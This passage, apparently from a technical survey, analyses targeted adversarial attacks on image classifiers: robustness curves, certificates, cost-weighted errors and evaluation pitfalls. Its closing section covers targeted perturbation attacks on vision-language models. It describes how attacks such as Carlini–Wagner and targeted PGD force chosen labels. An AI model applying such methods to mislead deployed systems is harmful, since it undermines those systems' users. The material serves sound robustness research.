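The nearest wrong label is c for (−1, 4) and b for (−1, 0). Reaching c from (−1, 4) requires changing only one coordinate, and the length of that change is the same in every norm. In ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the shortest path from (−1, 0) to b is a diagonal, whose length depends on the norm. Switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ therefore leaves the distance to c unchanged but shortens the distance to b by 29 per cent, so no single factor converts one curve into the other.

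The targeted curve for c fails in the same way, even though both inputs have the same source label and the same target label. Label c wins where x₁ and x₂ are both above 1. From (−1, 4) the attacker has to raise only x₁, but from (−1, 0) the attacker has to raise both coordinates to reach the corner at (1, 1). With one input at each point, the ℓ∞ curve for c jumps from 0 to 1 at ε = 2, whereas the ℓ2 curve jumps to 0.5 at ε = 2 and to 1 at ε ≈ 2.236. The pairwise distances from a to c are 2 for both inputs in all three norms, so they are still related by a common factor, as in the two-class theorem. The targeted distances lack a common factor only because c must also beat b.

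### A limit on how far away a chosen label can be

A targeted distance can be infinite, so it can exceed the boundary distance by any factor. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove a limit under two further assumptions. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the possible images fill a cube with one dimension per value, and the norm is ℓ2. The first assumption is that the network assigns label t to at least a share V of the cube's volume, which excludes labels it never assigns. The proof uses concentration of measure, the fact that in a high-dimensional cube nearly every point is close to any region that is not too small. Points farther than ε + ε₀ from t's region fill at most a share exp(−πε²) of the cube, where ε₀ = √(ln(1/V) / π).

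The other assumption concerns the data. If the images of class s are nowhere more than U times as dense as images spread evenly over the cube, then

S_st(ε + ε₀) ≥ 1 − U · exp(−πε²).

For a label that fills a thousandth of the cube, the extra distance ε₀ is 1.48, regardless of the number of pixels. But if the average squared change per pixel stays constant, the ℓ2 size of the whole change grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that, under these assumptions, the extra distance needed to reach the chosen label, relative to the size of the whole change, approaches zero as images get larger.

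This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The theorem compares upper limits on the targeted and untargeted distances, and the actual boundary distance may be far below its limit. The paper's measurements also show that the density assumption fails badly for real images. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, an average class fits into a box with a volume of about exp(−2,458). U is then at least exp(2,458), and the lower limit on S_st stays below zero until ε exceeds 28. For CIFAR-10, whose images have the same number of pixels, a common ℓ2 test value of ε is 0.5. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are questionable for real images and test the prediction by experiment.

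### Certificates against one label

A certificate against t is a proof that no change of size ε or less makes the classifier output t. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) credits Gopinath and colleagues with introducing this property as "targeted robustness". It is weaker than ordinary robustness because such a change may still make the classifier output a different wrong label. The survey describes targeted robustness as useful in practice when computing resources are limited.

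The usual proof that the network cannot predict t shows that the true label's score stays above t's for every allowed change, which requires one comparison of scores instead of K − 1. This condition is sufficient, since the network cannot predict t while another label scores higher, but it is not necessary. In the three-score example with c = 2x − 4, label a scores higher than c only up to a distance of 2 from x = 0, so even a perfect verifier that compares a with c cannot certify a larger distance, although the targeted distance is 3.

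Comparing t with a different rival can help. Label b scores higher than c for every x below 3, so a proof that compares b with c reaches the full distance of 3. If c is changed to 0.5x − 2, no single rival is enough. Label a scores higher than c up to a distance of 4, and b does so only up to 2, because c scores higher than b when x is below −2. But at every x, at least one of a and b scores higher than c. The exact condition is that at each point within ε some label, not necessarily the same one, scores higher than t. This is harder to prove because the verifier has to handle the maximum of several scores.

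Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, used the usual proof to check every source-to-target pair at an ℓ∞ size of 0.2 for a small MNIST network they had trained to be provably robust against all errors. The share of images for which the verifier could not rule out the error was 0.26 per cent for 1s becoming 9s, but 10 per cent for 9s becoming 4s. For a network without robust training, the share was 100 per cent for every pair.

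The inequalities between the curves also hold for certificates if N counts the wrong labels that the verifier fails to rule out. For the robustly trained network, the verifier failed to rule out at least one wrong label on 13.8 per cent of the test images. The certified random-target error is therefore between 1.5 per cent (13.8/9) and 13.8 per cent.

Randomized smoothing gives certificates against one label as well. Let p_y be the share of noisy copies that receive the true label and p_t the share that receive t. If the smoothed classifier is correct, Xin and colleagues show that no ℓ2 change shorter than

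(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_t) )

makes it output t. With σ = 0.5, suppose the true label gets 70 per cent of the votes, the runner-up 20 per cent and t only 1 per cent. The radius against t is 0.71, compared with 0.34 against the runner-up and hence against errors in general. For a group of unwanted labels, the formula uses the largest share in the group. If that share is 5 per cent, the radius is 0.54. Xin and colleagues prove that the radius against a single label in the group is never shorter than the radius against the whole group, which in turn is never shorter than the ordinary one.

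### Weighting errors by harm

A defender may care about several errors to different degrees. Zhang and Evans express this in a cost matrix, a table whose entry C_st is the harm done when an attacker turns an input of class s into label t. They call the resulting criterion cost-sensitive robustness. As a curve, it becomes

W(ε) = average over the inputs of the sum of C_yt over all wrong labels t with d_t(x) ≤ ε.

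This formula, which uses exact distances, is derived here. The "robust cost" of Zhang and Evans instead sums the costs of all labels that the verifier cannot rule out, so for the same inputs it is at least as large as W. They average only over classes with at least one costly error. Several of the earlier curves are special cases of W. Setting every cost to 1 / (K − 1) gives the random-target curve. Setting the costs for one target to 1 and all others to 0, and averaging over inputs that do not belong to the target class, gives the per-target curve.

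When all costs are 0 or 1, Zhang and Evans also report a "cost-sensitive robust error", the share of inputs with at least one costly label that the verifier cannot rule out. To reduce it, they add a penalty to the training loss that covers only costly labels and grows as the proofs against them get weaker. The table compares the results with training against all errors equally, for ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

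| Costly error | Data set | Certified error, equal training | Certified error, cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | MNIST | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Any other digit read as 8 | MNIST | 5.24% | 0.54% |
| 8 read as any other digit | MNIST | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Frog labelled as bird | CIFAR-10 | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Anything else labelled as deer | CIFAR-10 | 16.99% | 3.77% |

Accuracy on unchanged images stayed about the same on MNIST and improved slightly on CIFAR-10. Part of the improvement in certified error may come from networks that are easier to verify, not from longer targeted distances. The figures cover only the chosen misclassifications, and robustness against the others may have fallen.

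Zhang and Evans illustrated unequal costs with an example loosely based on cheque forgery. Reading a digit as a larger one costs the square of the difference, so reading a 1 as a 9 costs 64 and reading it as a 2 costs 1. Cost-sensitive training reduced the average robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947.

Adding up the costs can overstate the harm, because an attacker can produce only one label at a time. If labels with costs of 1 and 10 are both within reach, the sum is 11, but the attacker can do at most 10 units of harm. An alternative, derived here, averages the largest cost within reach of each input. If all costs are 1, it equals the ordinary curve R, whereas the sum equals (K − 1) · A. A defence can lower the sum by removing some of an input's reachable wrong labels, even if the most harmful one remains.

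Harm-weighted curves already exist in certified form. Zhang and Evans plotted how certified robustness to costly errors changes with ε, and Xin and colleagues did the same for smoothed classifiers. In Zhang and Evans's MNIST and CIFAR-10 examples, the advantage of cost-sensitive training grew with ε. Xin and colleagues found the largest gains at ℓ2 perturbation sizes up to 1.

Some of the figures Xin and colleagues report do not fit the definitions they give. When only one confusion is costly, the robust cost should be a fixed multiple of the share of inputs without a certificate, so a method that certifies more inputs should have a lower robust cost. But on CIFAR-10, one method certified 80.4 per cent of inputs and had a robust cost of 0.31, while another certified 50.4 per cent and had a robust cost of 0.18. Xin and colleagues must have computed at least one of the two measures differently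 from its printed definition.

They also tested their method on photographs of skin growths, using a cost matrix that weighted classifying a malignant growth as benign ten times as heavily as the opposite error. With two labels, each input has only one wrong label, so its targeted distance equals its boundary distance. The matrix can still weight errors on malignant growths more heavily than errors on benign ones, but it cannot distinguish between targets for the same input.

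## Estimating targeted curves and what targeted tests have found

A targeted curve is built from targeted distances, which are as hard to compute for a deep network as boundary distances. Exact values are known for some very small networks, such as the MNIST network that Carlini and colleagues checked with a solver. For larger networks, researchers rely on attacks. If an attack makes the classifier output t by changing the input by a certain length, then d_t is at most that length. Estimated per-target and random-target curves therefore lie on or below the true ones, as the estimated ordinary curve does.

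### The targeted loss

An untargeted attack tries to push the true label's lead below zero. A targeted attack needs a quantity that is negative only when t has the highest score:

M_t(x) = max over j ≠ t of z_j(x) − z_t(x).

This is the best rival's score minus the score of t. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner put it into the penalty of their ℓ2 attack, which becomes

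minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max( M_t(x + δ), 0 ).

Their version also lets the user require that the score for t exceed every other class's score by a margin κ. A positive κ makes the change larger, so κ must be 0 when estimating the smallest distance. To target t with PGD, one replaces the loss for the true label with the loss for t and minimizes it instead of maximizing it.

The three-score example from the previous section shows how such a search proceeds. The scores are 0 for a, x − 1 for b and 2x − 4 for c, the input is x = 0 and the target is c. At the start, M_c is 4 and falls by 2 per unit, so the linear estimate of the remaining distance is 2. After a step of 2, b has overtaken a, so M_c is 1 rather than 0. It now falls by 1 per unit, so another step of 1 brings the total to 3, the correct distance.

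If the score of c is 0.5x − 2, the same search never ends. The linear estimate sends it from 0 to 4, where b leads c by 3, then back to −2, where a leads c by 3, then to 4 again. Here c is unreachable, so no attack could succeed. But an attack can also fail this way when the target label has the highest score in a region the search never visits, so a failed attack does not show that a label is unreachable.

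The choice of loss affects the distances. On 1,000 MNIST cases, Carlini and Wagner compared a penalty based on M_t with one based on cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Both always reached the target, but the average size of the change was 25 to 29 per cent larger with cross-entropy. These averages are well above those in the paper's main results, possibly because they are averages of squared lengths. If so, the changes were only about 12 or 13 per cent longer with cross-entropy.

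### A target as the goal and as a search aid

When the attacker's goal is the label t, the attack succeeds only if the model outputs t. An untargeted attack can also aim at a particular label, to search in a direction it might not otherwise try, but any wrong label counts as a success.

Scionis and colleagues use targets in this second way when they steer runs towards the nine most likely wrong labels. In the three-score example, a run steered towards c would cross into b at x = 1 and record a distance of 1, although the targeted distance to c is 3. Their published distances are therefore upper limits on the boundary distance and cannot be used to draw a targeted curve. Targeted distances can, however, be used as upper limits on the boundary distance, because a change that produces a chosen wrong label is also an error.

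How much steering helps depends on the norm and the query budget. With 4,000 queries per image, Scionis and colleagues' greedy procedure chose no steered runs under any norm. With 12,000, it gave steered runs 5,200 queries under ℓ0 and 4,700 under ℓ2, but only 100 under ℓ∞ and none under ℓ1.

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tests steering in attacks that use only the network's outputs. Its method fixes a target label early in the run. On an ordinary ImageNet network, this saved queries on images of medium difficulty, which take between 100 and 5,000 iterations. On two adversarially trained networks, it made no significant difference. There, the SimBA attack succeeded on 22 to 28 per cent of images and the Square attack on 56 to 70 per cent, with or without a target.

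The paper attributes this to the adversarially trained networks leaving few images of medium difficulty. On the larger network, all but nine or ten of the 50 images either failed within 100 iterations or survived to the end of the budget. With so few images where a target could help, the test would probably miss a modest benefit. The paper also calls the surviving images "genuinely infeasible", which is too strong, because an attack that uses gradients might still break them.

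### The cost of attacking every label

The number of queries a targeted evaluation needs depends mainly on the number of labels attacked per image. The table assumes 1,000 images and 1,000 queries for each attack on one label. The last row gives the 12,000-query untargeted test by Scionis and colleagues for comparison.

| What is attacked | Attacks on one label | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|
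| One fixed target for all images | 1,000 | 1 million |
| One random wrong label per image | 1,000 | 1 million |
| All wrong labels, 10 classes | 9,000 | 9 million |
| All wrong labels, 1,000 classes | 999,000 | 999 million |
| Any error, 12,000 queries per image | – | 12 million |

On CIFAR-10, attacking every label takes less computation than the untargeted test. On ImageNet, it takes 83 times as much, even though the search for each label is much less thorough. Giving every ImageNet label 12,000 queries would take 12 billion passes.

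*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reports that the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack took 20.6 seconds per ImageNet image for one fairly easy target, on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card. At that speed, 999,000 attacks would take 238 days. Current hardware is much faster, but the ratio between the rows of the table stays the same.

### Sampling the labels

To estimate the random-target curve, it is enough to attack one wrong label per image, drawn at random. If N of an image's K − 1 wrong labels are within reach, an error-free attack succeeds with probability N / (K − 1), which is the image's contribution to the curve. Sampling therefore introduces no bias, whatever the number of labels, but attack error still lowers the estimate.

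Each pair of an image and a random label gives one distance, and the random-target curve is the distribution of these distances. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality therefore applies to it just as it does to an ordinary curve. With 1,000 randomly drawn images and one random label each, the 95 per cent band for sampling error is ±4.3 points over the whole curve. A comparison of two classifiers should use the same pairs for both, so that neither gets easier targets by luck.

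Drawing more labels per image helps only if the result varies between labels of the same image. If half of every image's wrong labels are within reach at some ε, 1,000 images give 95 per cent limits of about ±3.1 percentage points with one label per image and ±1.0 with ten. But if half of the images have all their wrong labels within reach and the others have none, one label per image is enough and the other nine add nothing. If more images are available, it is better to use the queries on those.

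The sampling has to match the average being estimated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give every pair of source and target classes equal weight. To estimate their average, one would first draw a source class uniformly, then an image from that class, then a target. None of these schemes gives reliable curves for individual targets on ImageNet, because with 1,000 images and 1,000 labels, each label is the target only about once.

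### Getting more from each run

An attack obtains the network's label at every point it visits, so a program can store the smallest change that produced each wrong label. One run then gives upper bounds on several targeted distances without extra queries. The earlier untargeted runs would have provided such bounds too if the programs had stored the labels.

Untargeted attacks tend to concentrate on a few labels. *Almost for Free* (2026) attacked an ImageNet network by passing pictures through a small filter, which the attacker had optimised on 1,000 examples. When the filter could make only mild changes, 39.1 per cent of the successful attacks produced the label "window screen". With stronger changes, "swing" was the most common label, at 20.1 per cent. If all labels were equally common, each would account for about 0.1 per cent. The five most common labels were all different at the two strengths,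 so a label that appears often at one perturbation size may hardly appear at another.

This is probably an extreme case, because a filter tends to alter every picture in a similar way, while most attacks search for a separate change for each image. The paper also does not give the total number of labels reached. (It prints the letters X and Y where the two numbers should be.)

Starting from a picture that already has the target label gives a finite limit for many more labels. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this approach for attackers who cannot see the network's scores. The attacker starts from a sample of the target class and moves it as far as possible towards the original input without losing the target label. Ten bisection steps along the straight line between the two pictures would take ten passes per label, or about 10 million passes for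 1,000 images and 999 labels. This is slightly fewer than the untargeted 12,000-query test. Most of the resulting limits would be very loose, but a full targeted attack could then concentrate on the labels that seem closest.

An untargeted certificate can save work because it covers every target label. If no change of size ε causes an error, then none produces any particular wrong label, so the certified radius is a lower limit on all 999 targeted distances. Suppose a verifier certifies 35 of 100 images at some ε, and attacks aimed at one random wrong label per image succeed on 12 of the other 65. Then a change of size ε can produce the sampled label for between 12 and 65 per cent of the images. Certifying more images against their sampled label alone could lower the upper limit.

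*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced CLEVER, also defines a version of the score for a chosen target. The paper compares average targeted scores with the average distances found by targeted attacks on networks for MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. Like the untargeted score, the targeted score can exceed the true distance.

### Why sampling fails for the hardest target

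The hardest-target curve counts an image only if every wrong label lies within ε. Testing only a sample of labels biases the curve upwards, because the hardest label in the sample is never harder than the hardest label overall. Suppose one of an image's 999 wrong labels lies beyond ε. A random sample of 100 labels omits it 90 per cent of the time, and the image is then wrongly counted. Even if ten labels lie beyond ε, the sample omits all of them about 35 per cent of the time.

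Weak attacks bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose all 999 labels are within reach and the attack finds each one with 99 per cent probability, independently of the others. It then reaches all 100 labels in a sample only 37 per cent of the time, and all 999 almost never. When labels are sampled and attacks are imperfect, the two errors partly cancel by an unknown amount, so the estimate may lie above or below the true curve. Attacking every label makes the estimate a lower limit again, though it may be too low to be useful.

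An upper limit on the hardest-target curve is easier to obtain. If a verifier proves that some wrong label cannot be reached by any perturbation within ε, the image does not count towards the curve at that ε. One certificate per image can be enough, if the guessed label is distant enough.

The ordinary curve does not have this problem. If we attack only a sample of the labels and keep the shortest distance, missing a label can only make that distance longer, as a weak attack does. Both errors lower the estimated curve, so it remains a lower bound on the true curve.

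### How much farther away a chosen label is

Carlini and Wagner measured how far, on average, their attacks moved an image when targeting the easiest, a random and the hardest wrong label. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. The attacks always produced the target label.

| Data set and norm | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
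|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Under ℓ2, a random label was 1.3 times as far away as the easiest one on MNIST, 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 3 times on ImageNet. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the nearest of the 999 other labels is likely to be unusually close, which should widen the gap. However, the three networks also differ in design and in the pictures they classify, so the table does not show how much of the increase comes from the number of labels.

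Part of the CIFAR-10 gap comes from the roughly one in five images that the network already misclassifies, whose distance to the easiest wrong label is zero. If the averages include these images, leaving them out raises the average for that distance from 0.17 to about 0.21 and lowers the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6.

According to the paper's text, the easiest and hardest labels for ImageNet are the extremes among 100 randomly chosen targets, but the same columns in the results table are headed "untargeted" and "least likely". Neither description gives the true hardest label, so the real average for it may be higher than 2.22. Carlini and Wagner also state that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel value is enough to give an ImageNet picture any desired label. That is a change of 1/255, or 0.0039, which is less than the average of 0.006 for a random label, so their claim cannot be true of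 every image and label.

Weak attacks exaggerate how much harder it is to make a network output a chosen wrong label than any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner tried the one-step fast gradient sign method on ImageNet with many step sizes. It caused some error on every image, but it reached a random target on only 2 per cent of images and the least likely label on none. A version with many small steps succeeded in 100, 99 and 98 per cent of cases, respectively.

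Xu and colleagues compared two fixed rules for choosing the target in a study on detecting adversarial examples. The target is either the label after the true one in the data set's list or the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They used the first 100 correctly classified images of each data set. The table gives their results for the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack.

| Data set | Distance, next label | Distance, least likely label | Success, next label | Success, least likely label |
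|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.87 | 3.22 | 99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.288 | 0.358 | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 0.666 | 1.027 | 90% | 97% |

The least likely label was farther away than the next label in the list, by 12 per cent on MNIST, 24 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 54 per cent on ImageNet. The next label is an arbitrary choice for digits, but ImageNet lists many related categories side by side, such as breeds of dog, so its next label is often an easy target. Oddly, the attack failed more often on the nearer target. If the averages cover only successful attacks, the two ImageNet distances also describe partly different sets of images.

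The same experiment shows why targeted and untargeted distances should come from equally strong attacks. On ImageNet, DeepFool, an untargeted attack, needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.726, while the targeted attack needed only 0.666 to reach the next label. An image's true untargeted distance is never longer than its true distance to a target label, so either DeepFool's changes were longer than necessary or the two attacks failed on different images.

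### Targeted curves and the dispute over logit pairing

Averages do not show the shape of a curve, but *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plots whole curves for both targeted and untargeted attacks. Dong and colleagues drew one random wrong label for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet images and attacked eight classifiers on each data set. They define the targeted success rate as the share of all images, including those misclassified before the attack, that receive the chosen label after it. Plotting this rate against ε gives an attack-based estimate of the random-target curve.

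The benchmark puts its targeted curves in an appendix, and none of its five main findings compares targeted with untargeted attacks. Its attacks are weaker than current ones, so the curves may lie well below the true ones.

Dong and colleagues also define accuracy under attack, the share of images that keep their true label. For targeted attacks, this is not one minus the success rate, because an attack aimed at t may miss t and still change the label to something else. The accuracy depends on the attack as well as the classifier, since unsuccessful attacks can leave an image in different places. Two attacks with the same targeted success rate can therefore give different accuracies.

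Researchers used this measure in a dispute over adversarial logit pairing. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained ImageNet classifiers to give similar raw scores, or logits, to a picture and its attacked version. They claimed state-of-the-art accuracy under attack, including 27.9 per cent under targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, compared with 1.5 per cent for ordinary adversarial training.

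Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the original test code lowered accuracy considerably. They then ran their own PGD attack, aimed at random labels, for up to 1,000 steps. At 16/255, the network output the target label for 98.6 per cent of images and the correct label for 0.6 per cent. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1 per cent.

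Engstrom and colleagues plotted both success rates for this network and an undefended one, with ε from 0 to 16/255. Their targeted plot is therefore a full random-target curve estimated by an attack. Kannan and colleagues replied privately that their published results came from other models, which they had not released. The attack refutes the claim for the released network, but not directly for the models that produced the 27.9 per cent figure.

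The original test had two weaknesses, both of which could make the defence look stronger than it was. First, it used targeted attacks, and Engstrom and colleagues note that a defence that withstands only targeted attacks is weaker than one that withstands untargeted attacks. Even if the test had found every successful attack on its random targets, the untargeted error rate could have been far higher. Second, its search was short. This seems to have mattered more at 16/255, because a longer attack that also aimed for random labels succeeded almost as often as the untargeted one.

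Kannan and colleagues justified using targets by citing advice from Athalye and colleagues to evaluate attacks on ImageNet classifiers with chosen labels. That advice suits demonstrating a strong attack, because producing a chosen label is harder than causing any error. Engstrom and colleagues object that it does not carry over to showing that a defence is secure, because the same difficulty makes a targeted attack easier to defend against. They object similarly to the use of targeted examples in training. These examples make the network favour one particular wrong label, whereas standard adversarial training looks for the change that most reduces the network's confidence in the true label.

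An earlier defence, defensive distillation, had also looked strong in a targeted test. It trains a network on the softened outputs of another network, and it reduced the success rate of a targeted attack called JSMA from 95 to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then reached every target on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-10, distillation increased the average ℓ2 distance to a random label from 0.33 to 0.60, a much smaller improvement than the JSMA result had suggested.

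### Differences between targets in recent tests

The curves from Engstrom and colleagues and from Dong and colleagues average over targets, which can hide large differences between targets. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a success rate for each target. Its attacker has no access to the network under attack and prepares the change to the image on CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text. The table gives the share of successful attacks on three CIFAR-100 networks.

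| Target | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 95.3% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| Tiger | 87.0% | 80.5% | 91.5% |
| Motorcycle | 82.4% | 87.1% | 83.9% |
| Cup | 65.3% | 75.8% | 79.9% |
| Road | 14.6% | 26.5% | 15.5% |

For the ResNet, the average success rate over the five targets is 69 per cent, which is not close to the figure for "road" and is little help in judging the risk for "bicycle". The paper suggests that networks recognise some classes by features such as colour, which small changes cannot easily imitate. If so, the targeted distance to "road" would be longer. But the attacker prepared the changes on the same model in all 15 cases, so the changes may have been poor for that class. An attack with access to each network could distinguish between these explanations. The success rates are for one setting only, so they do not give a curve for each target.

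*Opportunistic Target Selection* likewise reports success within a query budget, not a targeted curve over ε. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* uses targets to test a method that recovers the true label of an attacked picture. The method attacks the picture again and takes the first new label it finds. This works if the target label's region borders the true label's region, but it can fail if a third label lies between them, as b lies between a and c in the three-score example.

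The targets in that test are the second to fifth most likely labels. According to the paper, recovery should get harder further down this list, since less likely targets usually require larger changes. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, these are only four of the 999 possible targets, and probably among the easier ones. A curve based on them would tend to lie above the random-target curve if the attacks were equally strong.

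### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in free text, so they have no fixed list of labels. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two such models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, with untargeted PGD at several perturbation sizes. They measured accuracy with the standard metric of a visual question answering data set. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate without an attack but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger perturbation sizes. Because its accuracy started lower, the smaller loss does not by itself show which model answers more questions correctly at a given size.

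A targeted version of this test needs a rule for when the model has given the target answer. Suppose the target is "two" and the model writes "There are two dogs". An exact-match rule counts this as a failure, while a rule that looks for the word "two" counts it as a success, but would also accept "not two". For the same model and the same distances between pictures, a rule that accepts every answer another rule accepts gives a targeted curve that is at least as high at every ε.

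For the random-target and hardest-target curves, the tester similarly has to choose and state a list of target answers, and a different list can give a different curve. One cannot draw a random target uniformly from all possible sentences. For the hardest-target curve, a long enough list would probably include an answer that no change to the picture can produce. If the model picks its words partly at random, the same picture can produce the target on one run and not on the next, so the tester has to switch the randomness off or state how often the target must appear.
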